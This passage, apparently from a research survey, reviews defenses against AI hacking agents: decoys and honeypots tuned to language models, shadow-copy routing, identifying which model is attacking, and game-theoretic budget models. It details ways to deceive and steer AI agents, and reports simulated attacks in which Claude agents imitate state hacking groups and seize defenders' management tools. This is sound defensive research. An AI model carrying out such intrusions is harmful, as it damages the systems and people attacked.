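
These results may not hold for newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed defenses based on earlier work, including these two papers. Four models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attacked 15 web applications, with three tries at each. Attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, both without any defense and with all 13 in place. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival system and built the older defenses themselves, so they may not have used them to best effect. But *Say Shibboleth* also notes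 that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection.

AgentSnare, a system built by Wang and colleagues, places a fake maintenance login in front of the application, leading to an imitation computer that grows as the attacking agent explores. When the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one to suit what the agent seems to be looking for. Ordinary software records everything the agent has seen and keeps later answers consistent with it. To train the small model, Wang and colleagues generated several possible decoys at each step of a simulated attack and kept the one most likely to hold the attacker's attention.

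| Defense | Successful break-ins, of 60 | Share of the agent's actions spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 fixed measures | 29 | – |
| Cowrie, a standard honeypot | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot run by a language model | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

The agents were usually wrong when they believed they had finished, since 648 of their 724 valid claims of success rested on evidence from the decoy. Consistent replies were important. In a separate test on 15 applications, a larger model let the attacker into four when it made up replies without the record-keeping software and into one when it had the software. An agent designed to watch for deception got into three of the 15 applications when they had no defense and into none when AgentSnare defended them. The small model answered in about 0.16 seconds even with 32 attackers at once.

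However, the real application remained open throughout, and each agent had only 200 actions. About half of those actions went to the decoy, so an attacker with 400 could use as many on the real application as an attacker with 200 does when there is no defense. The zero therefore depends partly on the action limit and partly on agents stopping after an apparent success.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) also leaves the real application open. It adds a decoy page that no ordinary visitor would request and uses a language model to answer as the real application would. If an agent keeps attacking the page, AgentTrap tries to get it to hand over the key it uses to pay for its AI model.

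Eight publicly available attack agents, each using two models, made three attempts per model to break into an application with a real flaw. They succeeded in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 percent) without a defense and in 38 of 48 (79.2 percent) with AgentTrap. Two agents account for six of the eight prevented break-ins and all nine captured keys. The other six agents went from 35 successes to 33, which could easily be chance. AgentTrap is thus a weak defense for a system with a flaw that agents can readily exploit, though it can reveal something about some attackers.

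### Moving the intruder to a shadow copy

Once the defense from Roh and colleagues confirms that a visitor is an intruder, it sends all of the visitor's further requests to a shadow copy of the application, so it does not depend on what the agent prefers to attack. Security researchers have used this idea since at least 2005, but Roh and colleagues combined it with decoys that AI agents plan from the application's source code.

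Before any attack, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 reads the code and settings, tests a spare copy of the application, and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second agent uses the list to design fake pages, hints that lead to them, and honeytokens. Automatic checks then reject any plan that changes how the real application behaves. Planning cost a median of $2.02 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

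During an attack, a router, ordinary software that directs each request, sorts visitors into normal, suspect and confirmed. Visitors become suspect if they send something that looks like an attack or request many pages that do not exist. The router confirms them as intruders if they touch a decoy, use a honeytoken or attack one of the predicted places. It sends the confirming request and all later requests from that visitor to the shadow copy, which has its own network, storage and fake secret. It also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds.

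Roh and colleagues tested the method first against Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 web applications with known critical flaws, and then against ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To check that the method did not depend on those 40 applications, they built 20 new tasks. They also tried an extended version, in which a language model adds more decoys to the shadow copy during the attack and the router has extra rules for confirming intruders.

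| Attacker and tasks | Real compromises, no defense | Planned decoys and router | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, only 31 of the 40 runs against the planned decoys were valid. For the 30 tasks that ARTEX had compromised without a defense and that had a valid run with one, the true compromise rate with the defense could still be as high as 11.6 percent. The extended version cost nearly $2 more per attack, and its differences from the simpler version were not statistically significant.

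With the planned decoys, ARTEX still broke into the shadow copy on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, while the real application stayed intact. Intruders will take control of the shadow copy, so it has to be isolated, with no route back to the real network.

The real application is at risk until the router confirms an intruder. The router confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests and 26.9 seconds on the 40 tasks, and after five requests and 20.2 seconds on the new tasks. In two of the 31 valid runs on the 40 tasks, attack requests reached the real application before confirmation but did no damage. The slowest confirmation came after more than 31,000 requests, all to a page that did not exist.

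The planning agent named the part of the application that contained the real flaw in only 22 of 39 plans. The router still caught ARTEX when the plan missed the flaw, because ARTEX tried other things first. The attackers in these tests did not know what flaw to look for. An attacker who did might need only two or three requests, as the sample attacks for the easy new tasks did, and could succeed before touching anything that gives the intrusion away. Known flaws therefore still need to be patched even when the router is in use.

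Roh and colleagues ran each task once per defense, so they could not measure how much the results vary from run to run. They also did not compare their system with one that blocks intruders as soon as it confirms them, which might have protected the real applications equally well. The shadow copy's advantage would then be that the intruder wastes time, reports false results and reveals methods to the defenders. No test included an intruder who changed identity. Each attacker used a single connection point that the router treated as one visitor, but on the open internet the router would treat an intruder who switched address as a normal visitor again. Storm-0940's flood of sign-ins shows that attackers can start again many times.

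### Costs to legitimate users

Disguises can slow machines down or break services, as Thakoor and colleagues note. They can also confuse the firm's own administrators, who need an accurate list of what each machine runs. Changing addresses interrupts connections. These problems are predictable, so a defender can include them in the game as limits on which disguises to use and how often to change addresses.

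The harm from mistaking a customer for an intruder is harder to estimate. A blocked customer sees an error and can complain, but one redirected to a shadow copy may place an order that the real shop never receives. Roh and colleagues tested an automated visitor that followed ordinary links. In 117 runs, the system marked it as a suspect twice and never confirmed it as an intruder. Even if the runs were independent, zero confirmations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, or 300 people a day at a shop with 10,000 daily visitors. The visitor also did not log in, search or upload anything, which are the activities most likely to resemble an attack.

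The router never moved anyone back, and Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way of releasing people. Ghifiardi notes that many people in an office or on a mobile network can share one IP address, so a response aimed at that address affects all of them. A defender should tie the response to a login session where possible, send people to a shadow copy only on evidence as strong as the use of a honeytoken, and respond to weaker evidence with closer monitoring.

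### The legal risk of striking back

Some of these defenses also act on the attacker's computer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed that a defender could induce an agent to run untrusted code, which might give the defender a way into the attacker's systems. *Say Shibboleth* describes BlackSea, a system that uses files left on a honeypot to run its code on the attacker's machine and collect intelligence.

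Accessing an intruder's computer without permission is legally dangerous for a private company. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorization and makes no exception for victims of an intrusion, and many other countries have similar laws. The computer may also belong to someone else, since intruders often work through machines they have already broken into, or to a security tester hired by another department of the company.

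Capturing a key, as AgentTrap does, is less intrusive but has the same problem. Attackers sometimes use stolen keys, so a captured one may belong to another victim. Reporting the key to the AI company, which can cancel it and investigate, is much safer than using it to look around the account. Decoys and shadow copies that stay on the defender's own systems avoid most of this risk. The strongest results, from AgentSnare and from Roh and colleagues, did not require striking back.

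## Facing many attackers who use the same few models

The defenses in the last two sections worked much better against some AI models than others. Tracebit's lures, for example, were far less effective against Astra than against the other six models. A firm can't choose which models its attackers use, so it needs a plan that works against a mixture of models. It also needs to know how much the attackers have in common, because attackers who share a model may all get past the same defense.

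### Several types of attacker

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender knows how likely each type of attacker is, but not which type it faces. Each type has its own payoffs and makes the best reply to the defender's plan. The defender looks for the plan with the lowest average loss across types. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, developed the solution method that the Los Angeles airport system used.

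For AI-driven campaigns, the types can be model families, groups of models similar enough to share weaknesses. Suppose half of the firm's attackers use family A, for which the database, mail server and test machine are worth 10, 6 and 4, as before. The other half use family B, which tends to attack mail servers, so the mail server is worth 10 and the other two 4 each. Attackers using either family lose 2 when caught. The firm's losses are still 10, 6 and 4, and it has one unit of monitoring.

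| Plan | Coverage of database, mail server, test machine | Loss to family A | Loss to family B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against A alone | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 3.56 | 4.00 | 3.78 |
| Best against B alone | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 8.00 | 2.40 | 5.20 |
| Best against the mixture | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 |

Planning for the wrong family can be expensive. The plan for B leaves the database almost unwatched, and family A takes advantage of this.

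With two types and three systems, the firm could solve one linear program for each of the nine combinations of replies. DOBSS, the method that Paruchuri and colleagues introduced, solves one larger program instead. Let *p*ₜ be the share of attackers of type *t*, *a*ₜ the payoff of that type's best target, ℓₜ the firm's loss to that type, and *M* a number larger than any difference between payoffs. The switch *z*ₜᵢ is 1 if type *t* attacks system *i*, and 0 otherwise. In the firm's game, the program is:

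Minimize Σₜ pₜℓₜ

subject to, for every type t and system i:

0 ≤ aₜ − Aₜ(i, c) ≤ M(1 − zₜᵢ)

ℓₜ ≥ D(i, c) − M(1 − zₜᵢ)

Σᵢ zₜᵢ = 1, with the coverages within the budget.

When a switch is 1, the first constraint requires system *i* to be the type's best target, and the second counts the loss there as the firm's loss. When it is 0, neither constraint restricts the plan. With five types and three systems, this takes 15 switches, compared with 243 separate linear programs.

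The problem remains NP-hard, so large games can still take a long time to solve. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) also note in *Catcher-Evader Games* that with several types of attacker, the best plan when attackers can see it generally differs from the Nash plan. A firm facing several types therefore has to judge how much its attackers know about its plan, whereas a firm facing one type could use the same plan whether or not the attacker had seen it.

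### Several attackers in the network at once

*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) adds attackers who move through the network at the same time and a defender who learns from what they do. A machine is worth less the farther it is from a target. With the paper's usual discount factor of 0.4 per step, a machine two steps from a target worth 20 is worth 20 × 0.4² = 3.2. Each step requires an exploit, which has a cost, and every attacker takes the lowest-cost route its exploits allow. A honeypot catches any attacker who reaches it.

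The attacker types differ in their targets and skills. In the main example, low-skill attackers have four of the eight exploits, medium-skill attackers six and high-skill attackers all eight. After each round, the defender multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to act as observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the three types start out equally likely and an attacker uses an exploit that low-skill attackers lack. The probability of the low-skill type drops to zero, and the other two each rise to one half if they were equally likely to use that exploit. The defender then solves the game again and moves the honeypots.

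Park and Dagher tested seven pairs of attackers on a network of 15 machines, and no attacker succeeded from the third round on. But in at least five of the seven pairs, one or both attackers got through in the first round. The defender learned about the attackers partly by being breached, which helps little against an intruder who finishes in three hours and doesn't come back.

They also tested their method on networks of 100 machines, comparing it with placing honeypots at random or on the most valuable machines. Their method did better overall, although with a single honeypot it sometimes did worse than both, because in the first round it treated all types as equally likely. It solved networks of 500 machines in about a second. When the discount factor was 0.3 or less, the best plan used no honeypots, so the result depends heavily on a number the defender has to guess.

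The tests had only two attackers at a time. The program uses one switch for every combination of the attackers' routes, so two attackers with ten routes each need 100 switches, and six need a million. In Park and Dagher's formulas, one attacker's reward doesn't depend on what the others do, so giving each attacker its own switches, as DOBSS does, should avoid most of this growth.

A bigger gap is that the model treats the attackers' types as unrelated. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) instead draws all the attackers' types from one joint distribution, so learning one attacker's type can change what the defender expects of the others. This suits attackers who share models, if the defender can estimate how similar the attackers are.

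### How alike AI attackers are

Models from the same developer can differ widely in how readily they fall for traps. *Hacking the Hackers* reports questionnaire trap rates of 92, 77 and 73 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and 82 and 72 percent for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest rate of the 21 models, 61 percent, and Kimi K2.5 tied for the highest, 92 percent. Each rate is based on 71 snapshots with decoys, so the gap between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could be chance, but the gap between the Kimi models almost certainly isn't. Defenders may need to treat two models from one developer as different families when planning.

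The chance of detection varies less than the trap rates do. If 10 of 20 machines are decoys and an intruder comes across three machines, the chance of an alarm is 67 percent at the lowest trap rate and 86 percent at the highest.

Two models with the same trap rate don't necessarily fall for the same traps. No study in this area has measured how often they do, but other tasks provide some evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Matching errors were more likely between models that shared a developer or an underlying design, and between more accurate models, even those from different developers. Two models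 from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model on forecasting questions. For *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent agents they are worth is

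N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten such agents are worth about 1.4. The figure ranged from about 1.2 for one model family to 1.6 for another.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that any measure of similarity between models depends on what counts as independence and on which models and tasks are compared. Agreement on exam questions is weak evidence that two hacking agents will open the same fake file. A defender should measure similarity on its own decoys, using the models its attackers are likely to use.

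### Identifying the model behind an attack

A defender that can tell which model is attacking can choose its defenses to suit that model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) identified 14 models from how they browsed websites, scoring up to 96 percent on a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications.

*Say Shibboleth* applies the idea to attackers. Its honeypot services offer bait, such as fake credentials, but first ask the visitor to name its model and write a few short work records, as a company's change-control system might. Software checks whether the name is plausible and, if it isn't, compares the writing style with samples from known models.

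In tests with 15 models, this combination identified the right one in 90 to 92 percent of runs on the two services that collected writing. Most of that accuracy came from the stated name, which was right 84 to 90 percent of the time on its own. Many agents first gave the name of a retired model, so the software skips names that agents often give wrongly and takes the first plausible one. Writing style alone was right 36 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. Accuracy barely fell when the software had no samples of the attacker's task or of its harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

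A separate honeypot used fixed rules to identify which of four harnesses was in use, and it was correct in 92 percent of runs. Harnesses differ in how long they let a command run and whether they hide passwords from the model, and these differences show up in the requests that reach the server.

The method is less accurate when attackers try to hide which model they use. In a test with six models, telling the models to give a false name cut the accuracy of the names they gave from 95 percent to 8 percent. Writing style still identified the model 77 percent of the time, but the test used a single task, and style had been much less accurate with all 15 models to choose from. The defender can add a new model with a few sample runs and no retraining, which matters when models change every few weeks.

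Even accurate identification of the attacker's model family is of limited use if the best plans for the families are similar. Knowing the family before choosing a monitoring plan would cut the firm's average loss from 3.50 to 2.98. If identification were right 90 percent of the time, the loss would fall to 3.28, and at 77 percent only to 3.44. Identification would help more in choosing lures, whose effects differ much more from model to model.

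Identifying the model used in an attack doesn't identify the person using it, and AI makes identifying that person harder. Investigators often attribute an attack by comparing its methods with those of known groups. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five state-linked groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group, in 20 attacks on two simulated networks with AI defenders. On the network where the attacks got furthest, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques matched the public record of the imitated group.

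All 20 attacks opened with the same techniques: scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the simulated office network, the agents also took over the defenders' own remote-management tool, a step not in any of the groups' profiles. All the attacks used the same Claude model and harness, so some of these habits may be particular to Claude. Still, early behavior is better evidence of the model than of the group behind it, so a defender should define attacker types by model family, not suspected country.

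### When one failure lets many attackers in

Algorithmic monoculture is researchers' term for many decision-makers relying on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the idea in 2021, in work showing that shared models can lead to shared failures. In security, shared failures among attackers help the defender, so the danger is that attackers using the same model all succeed.

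Suppose a countermeasure works against any given model family with probability 0.8. If it works, it stops every campaign run on that family, and if it doesn't, it stops none of them. Of 100 campaigns, it stops 80 on average, however many families they use. If family *f* runs a share *s*_f of the campaigns, and the families are independent, the standard deviation of the number stopped is

100 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × Σ s_f²)

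| Campaigns | Average stopped | Standard deviation | Chance that none are stopped | Chance that all are stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80 | 4 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Five equal families | 80 | 18 | 0.03% | 33% |
| One family | 80 | 40 | 20% | 80% |

Whether the shared model is bad for the defender depends on how many break-ins the defender can survive. If a single break-in would ruin a firm, it should prefer its attackers to share a model, because it then has an 80 percent chance of stopping all of them. A firm that can recover from 20 break-ins but not 100 should prefer its attackers to use different models.

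A few small families add little variety when one family dominates. If one family runs 70 campaigns and three others run 10 each, the standard deviation is 29, about the same as with two equal families. The FBI found that one line of cheap models dominates on the ARTEX installations that analysts have examined, and this matters more than the number of models available.

The all-or-nothing assumption is too strong, because runs of the same model differ. In Erdem's test, each model broke into the same target on some attempts and failed on others. If the outcomes of campaigns sharing a model had a correlation of 0.68, as the forecasting errors did, the standard deviation for one family would be 33 instead of 40. But outcomes for separate families probably aren't independent. A correlation of 0.3 among the five families would raise the standard deviation from 18 to 27.

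### Tailoring, mixing and model updates

Tailoring a defense to one model family makes sense when that family is common enough. Suppose a lure built for one family stops 95 percent of its attacks but only 50 percent of attacks from other families, while a general lure stops 80 percent of both. The tailored lure is better if the family accounts for more than two thirds of attacks. Against a single intruder, it is better once the firm is more than two-thirds sure that the intruder is using that family.

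Mixing countermeasures protects a firm if its preferred one fails. Suppose all 100 campaigns use the same model family, and the firm has two countermeasures, each with an independent 80 percent chance of working against it. Assigning each countermeasure to half of the campaigns stops 80 on average, the same as using one countermeasure on all of them, but the chance of stopping none falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. If the firm's staff can contain 50 break-ins, the average number they cannot contain falls from 10 to 2. Using both countermeasures on every campaign would stop 96 on average, if the firm can afford it.

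These gains depend on the countermeasures failing for different reasons. Two lures that both rely on a model treating a false document as real may well fail together. A lure is better paired with a defense that works however the model treats the document, such as network segmentation. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the agents took over machines in all ten attacks on a loosely divided office network. On a network split into isolated segments, they took over no machines in nine of ten attacks, and in the tenth they took over two after the defender had stopped.

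Model updates can weaken a tailored countermeasure against many attackers at once, because attackers may switch to the new version at about the same time. If the countermeasure had an independent 80 percent chance of working after each update, it would have only a 41 percent chance of working after each of four updates. Tracebit's first lures, for example, worked by setting off the attacking model's safety rules, which vary between developers and can change with any release.

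Ordinary decoys are less affected by a model change than tailored lures are. In the 20-machine example, the fall in trap rate from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 would lower the chance of an alarm from 86 to 76 percent. When a popular model changes, a defender can leave ordinary decoys in place but should test tailored lures against the new version on an isolated copy of the network. Until the results are in, the defender should use the general defense.

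## Dividing one budget among monitoring, decoys and obfuscation

The plans described so far assume fixed amounts of monitoring, decoys and obfuscation. A firm pays for all three from one budget, and dividing it is difficult because the value of each depends on how much the firm has of the others.

### The rule of equal marginal returns

The usual rule for dividing a budget is to shift money between defenses until the last dollar spent on each prevents the same expected loss. If the last $1,000 spent on monitoring prevents $3,000 of expected loss and the last $1,000 spent on decoys prevents $1,000, the firm should move money from decoys to monitoring. Each extra dollar spent on a defense usually prevents less loss than the one before, so the gap closes as the money moves. A defense gets nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less loss than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

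Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply this rule to a defender who can pay to find and fix weaknesses faster, to end break-ins faster, or both. The attacker sees both speeds and then decides how much effort to put into searching for a weakness. If the defender finds weaknesses at rate *m* and ends break-ins at rate μ, the chance of a break-in is

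1 − √(mμ/θ)

and it is zero once *m*μ reaches θ. The threshold θ rises with the value of a break-in to the attacker and falls as searching gets more expensive, so cheap attacks are harder to deter.

In the numerical example, when searching costs the attacker 0.125 per unit of effort, deterrence is not worth its cost, and the defender should spend all the new money on ending break-ins faster. This plan leaves an intruder inside for 0.30 units of time per opportunity, at a total cost of 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who could pay only for finding weaknesses. When searching costs the attacker twice as much, the defender should pay for both finding weaknesses and ending break-ins faster, and at a cost of 0.6 it should buy enough of both to deter the attacker. The numbers are illustrative and the model is about weaknesses in AI systems, but networks probably follow the same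 pattern, in which a fast response is worth more when attacks cost less.

The rule works in this model because the defender already has some of both capabilities, and because a plan that can't be improved by small changes is also the best plan overall. Neither condition holds for a firm that starts with no decoys and nobody to answer their alarms.

### Why decoys and monitoring have to be bought together

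A decoy's alarm is useless if nobody investigates it. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) call turning security signals into defensive action "absorption", and argue that AI makes signals plentiful but absorption remains scarce. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical large organization's security team may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false. If the team can check one alert in ten and picks them at random, a decoy's alarm in the same queue has a 10 percent chance of being checked, however convincing the decoy is.

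Hiring more analysts to review alerts can reduce the share of attacks detected. In a model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), raising analysts' capacity from 12 percent of alerts to all of them cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6 to 0.7 percent. But it also cut the detection rate from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, because the model's analysts wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten. Decoy alarms are rarely false, so they should have their own queue and trigger an automatic response. Ghifiardi tested such a response on a group of AI agents attacking together. Three of them used a fake key and immediately lost access. The system refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access.

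Obfuscation can help or hinder monitoring and decoys. A firm that makes its whole network hard to read may hide the decoys it wants intruders to find, but obfuscation that slows an intruder gives staff more time to respond. In Tracebit's October test, 41 of 71 attacks on a network with ordinary decoys had reached an objective within five minutes, compared with none of 70 when all nine lures were in place.

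### What the joint models find

Models from 2025 and 2026 join several parts of the problem, though none of those below divides one budget among all three means.

Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception*, combine decoys on a computer network with physical ones. They model a site guarded by unmanned vehicles, using the eight-system network that Rahman and colleagues later reused. Each computer system has a physical replica and each physical device has a computer replica, so a fake vehicle or sensor accompanies a decoy server. They argue that a decoy in only one domain leaves inconsistencies that help an intruder identify the real systems.

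The coordinated plan scored better than computer decoys alone or physical decoys alone. With the newer severity scores for software flaws, it scored -48.94, compared with -87.0 for random placement, where closer to zero is better. A plan that put every decoy in one place, apparently the industrial controller, scored -102. The controller is the least valuable system in the model, so outscoring this plan is weak evidence for the coordinated one.

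These results are calculations, with no test of whether pairing makes decoys more convincing to intruders. The model also counts every touch on a decoy as a capture, which assumes that somebody responds to every alarm.

Sayed and colleagues then removed each flaw in turn and solved the game again to measure the value of patching it. Fixing Log4Shell improved the defender's score from -48.94 to -26.49, while fixing any of five other flaws left the score unchanged. Patching therefore competes for the same budget, and one well-chosen patch can help the defender more than a lot of deception.

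*Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* (Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen, 2026) measures the value of deception by solving two games, identical except that only one has decoys, and taking the difference between the defender's results. This value can reach zero if decoys cost too much or intruders recognize them too easily. The comparison is fairer than counting alarms, because a decoy can raise many alarms without improving the defender's result.

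Returns can also change abruptly. In one case in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), the defender gains from a larger share of honeypots until the share reaches a threshold where both sides' behavior changes, so the best share is just below that threshold. A firm that used the return on its last honeypot to decide whether to add another would go past the threshold.

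Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that detection cannot substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible and no review can intercept it in time. Data theft, for example, cannot be reversed. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) distinguishes decoys, which make a campaign less rewarding, from blocks on outgoing traffic, which remove data theft from the possible outcomes. For records whose loss could not be undone, the block should take priority over any decoy.

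### Six units to spend

Suppose a firm has a budget of six units, each worth two staff hours a week or the equivalent in software and fees. The response curves in this example are invented. Their shape is plausible, but nobody has measured them on a real network.

The firm puts *k* decoys on the intruder's path. The intruder touches each with probability *t*, the trap rate, and so touches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *t*)ᵏ. With *u* units of monitoring, the firm answers an alarm in time with probability 1 − 0.5ᵘ, which is 50 percent for one unit, 75 percent for two and 94 percent for four. Each of *o* units of obfuscation multiplies the intruder's chance of success by 0.8. Altogether, the intruder succeeds with probability

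(1 − (1 − (1 − t)ᵏ)(1 − 0.5ᵘ)) × 0.8ᵒ

The AI models' trap rate in the questionnaire described earlier gives *t* = 0.785. With 2 decoys and 4 units of monitoring, the intruder misses both decoys with probability 0.215² = 0.046 and touches at least one with probability 0.954. The firm responds in time with probability 0.9375, so it stops the intruder with probability 0.954 × 0.9375 = 0.894. The intruder succeeds with probability 0.106.

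There are only 28 ways to divide six units among monitoring, decoys and obfuscation, so a spreadsheet can evaluate them all. The table shows some of them for three trap rates: 0.785, the human rate of 0.37, and 0.03, a cautious figure for an agent that recognizes nearly all common honeypots.

| Decoys | Monitoring | Obfuscation | Success at t = 0.785 | At t = 0.37 | At t = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
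| 2 | 4 | 0 | **10.6%** | 43.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 13.2% | 37.8% | 75.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 13.4% | 34.4% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 18.2% | 35.1% | 61.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 26.2% | **26.2%** | **26.2%** |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the AI models' average trap rate, the best split is 2 decoys, 4 units of monitoring and no obfuscation. At the two lower trap rates, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on obfuscation. By Shahin and colleagues' measure, decoys are worth 15.6 percentage points (26.2 minus 10.6) at the average rate and nothing at the two lower rates.

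A firm that buys one unit at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, would never find the first plan. Its first decoy would gain nothing without monitoring, and its first unit of monitoring would gain nothing without a decoy, while a first unit of obfuscation would cut the intruder's success rate by 20 points. Obfuscation would remain the best single purchase at every later step, so the firm would end with six units of it and an intruder success rate of 26.2 percent. Moving any one of those units to decoys or monitoring raises the rate to 32.8 percent, so testing one-unit changes wouldn't reveal the mistake.

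The firm escapes this trap by considering the first decoy and the first unit of monitoring as a pair. At *t* = 0.785, the pair cuts success from 100 to 60.8 percent, while two units of obfuscation cut it to 64 percent. After that, buying the best single unit each time works:

| Purchase | Intruder's success afterwards |
|---|---|
| First decoy and first unit of monitoring | 60.8% |
| Second unit of monitoring | 41.1% |
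| Second decoy | 28.5% |
| Third unit of monitoring | 16.5% |
| Fourth unit of monitoring | 10.6% |

Decoys and monitoring are complements, meaning each is worth more when the firm has more of the other. A second decoy cuts the attacker's success by 8.4 points if the firm has one unit of monitoring and by 15.8 points if it has four.

For a single type of intruder, obfuscation alone is best when the trap rate is below about 0.46. From there to about 0.7, the best split is 3 decoys and 3 units of monitoring, and from 0.7 to 0.97 it is 2 decoys and 4 units of monitoring. Every AI model in the questionnaire has a trap rate within these last two ranges, so the firm should pair decoys with monitoring against them even if it doesn't know the precise rate.

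### A mixture of intruders

With a known mixture of attackers, the firm can minimize the average success rate, as in a Bayesian game. Let *p* be the share of intruders with a trap rate of 0.785, and suppose the rest have a rate of 0.03. The average success rates, in percent, are:

2 decoys, 4 monitoring: 94.46 − 83.88p

2 decoys, 3 monitoring, 1 obfuscation: 75.86 − 62.63p

6 obfuscation: 26.21

The second and third plans do equally well when *p* = (75.86 − 26.21)/62.63 = 0.793, and the first and second do equally well when *p* = (94.46 − 75.86)/(83.88 − 62.63) = 0.875. Comparing all 28 splits confirms that no other plan beats the best of these three at any *p*. Obfuscation alone is therefore best until about 79 percent of intruders are the type that takes bait, the mixed plan is best from there to about 87.5 percent, and 2 decoys with 4 units of monitoring are best above that.

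If 10 percent of intruders avoid decoys, they account for half of all successful intrusions against the plan with 2 decoys and 4 units of monitoring.

The firm should calculate the success rate for each type of intruder and then average the results, because averaging the trap rates first can lead it to choose the wrong defenses. If 80 percent of intruders have a trap rate of 0.785 and 20 percent have a rate of 0.03, the average is 0.634. At that rate, the formula recommends 3 decoys and 3 units of monitoring and predicts an intruder success rate of 16.8 percent. Against the actual mixture, the success rate would be 29.2 percent, which is worse than with obfuscation alone.

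### How far to trust the answer

The recommendation for human intruders depends heavily on an invented figure, the 0.8 by which each unit of obfuscation multiplies success. If this factor were 0.84, the best plan at *t* = 0.37 would switch from all obfuscation to 3 decoys and 3 units of monitoring. The recommendation for AI intruders at *t* = 0.785 is less sensitive to the factor, since obfuscation alone would be best only if it were below about 0.69.

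The formula also assumes that obfuscation leaves the decoys as easy to find as before. If each unit of obfuscation multiplied the trap rate by 0.8, the plan with 2 decoys, 3 monitoring and 1 obfuscation would let in 19.7 percent of the intruders who take bait, up from 13.2 percent, and would no longer be best for any mixture. If the unit of obfuscation instead slowed intruders enough to make each unit of monitoring count double, the same plan would let in only 4.9 percent. A firm should find out which effect its own obfuscation has before funding it alongside the other defenses.

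Simultaneous attacks are a bigger problem. *Game Petri Nets* models response capacity as a stock shared by all current campaigns. If two intruders arrive at once and the defender splits the 4 units of monitoring evenly between them, each succeeds 28.5 percent of the time, and obfuscation alone would have been better. Attackers who run campaigns in parallel make such overlaps more likely. This is another reason to automate the response to decoy alarms, because software can cut off ten intruders about as easily as one.

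The example understates the value of monitoring in two ways. It assumes monitoring only responds to decoy alarms, although in practice monitoring also catches intruders on real systems. It also leaves out the value of learning who is attacking. A firm that spent its whole budget on obfuscation would learn little about this, because obfuscation produces no alarms of its own.

### A procedure for a small organization

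A small organization should measure its response time first, since the value of its decoys depends on it. It can set off its own decoy alarms at random hours, including nights and weekends, and record how long staff take to act on each one. A firm whose only analyst works 40 of the week's 168 hours can answer at most 24 percent of alarms that arrive at random times. Even with 2 decoys and a trap rate of 0.785, intruders would succeed 77 percent of the time.

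Dividing the budget also requires knowing the full cost of each defense. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues count shared equipment, the upkeep of each decoy environment, AI computing, staff time and the risk that the deception causes harm. They cut their AI honeypot's computing use by about 63 percent per session through measures such as answering routine commands with ordinary software and shortening the text sent to the language model. Their test did not measure staff time, which is probably the largest cost for a small firm.

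The third input is the trap rate of the firm's own decoys, estimated separately for each model family attackers are likely to use. The effect of obfuscation comes last because it is the hardest to measure.

With these estimates, the organization can proceed as follows:

1. Patch the flaws that intruders would use first, and block the outcomes that nobody could reverse, such as bulk copying of customer records out of the network.
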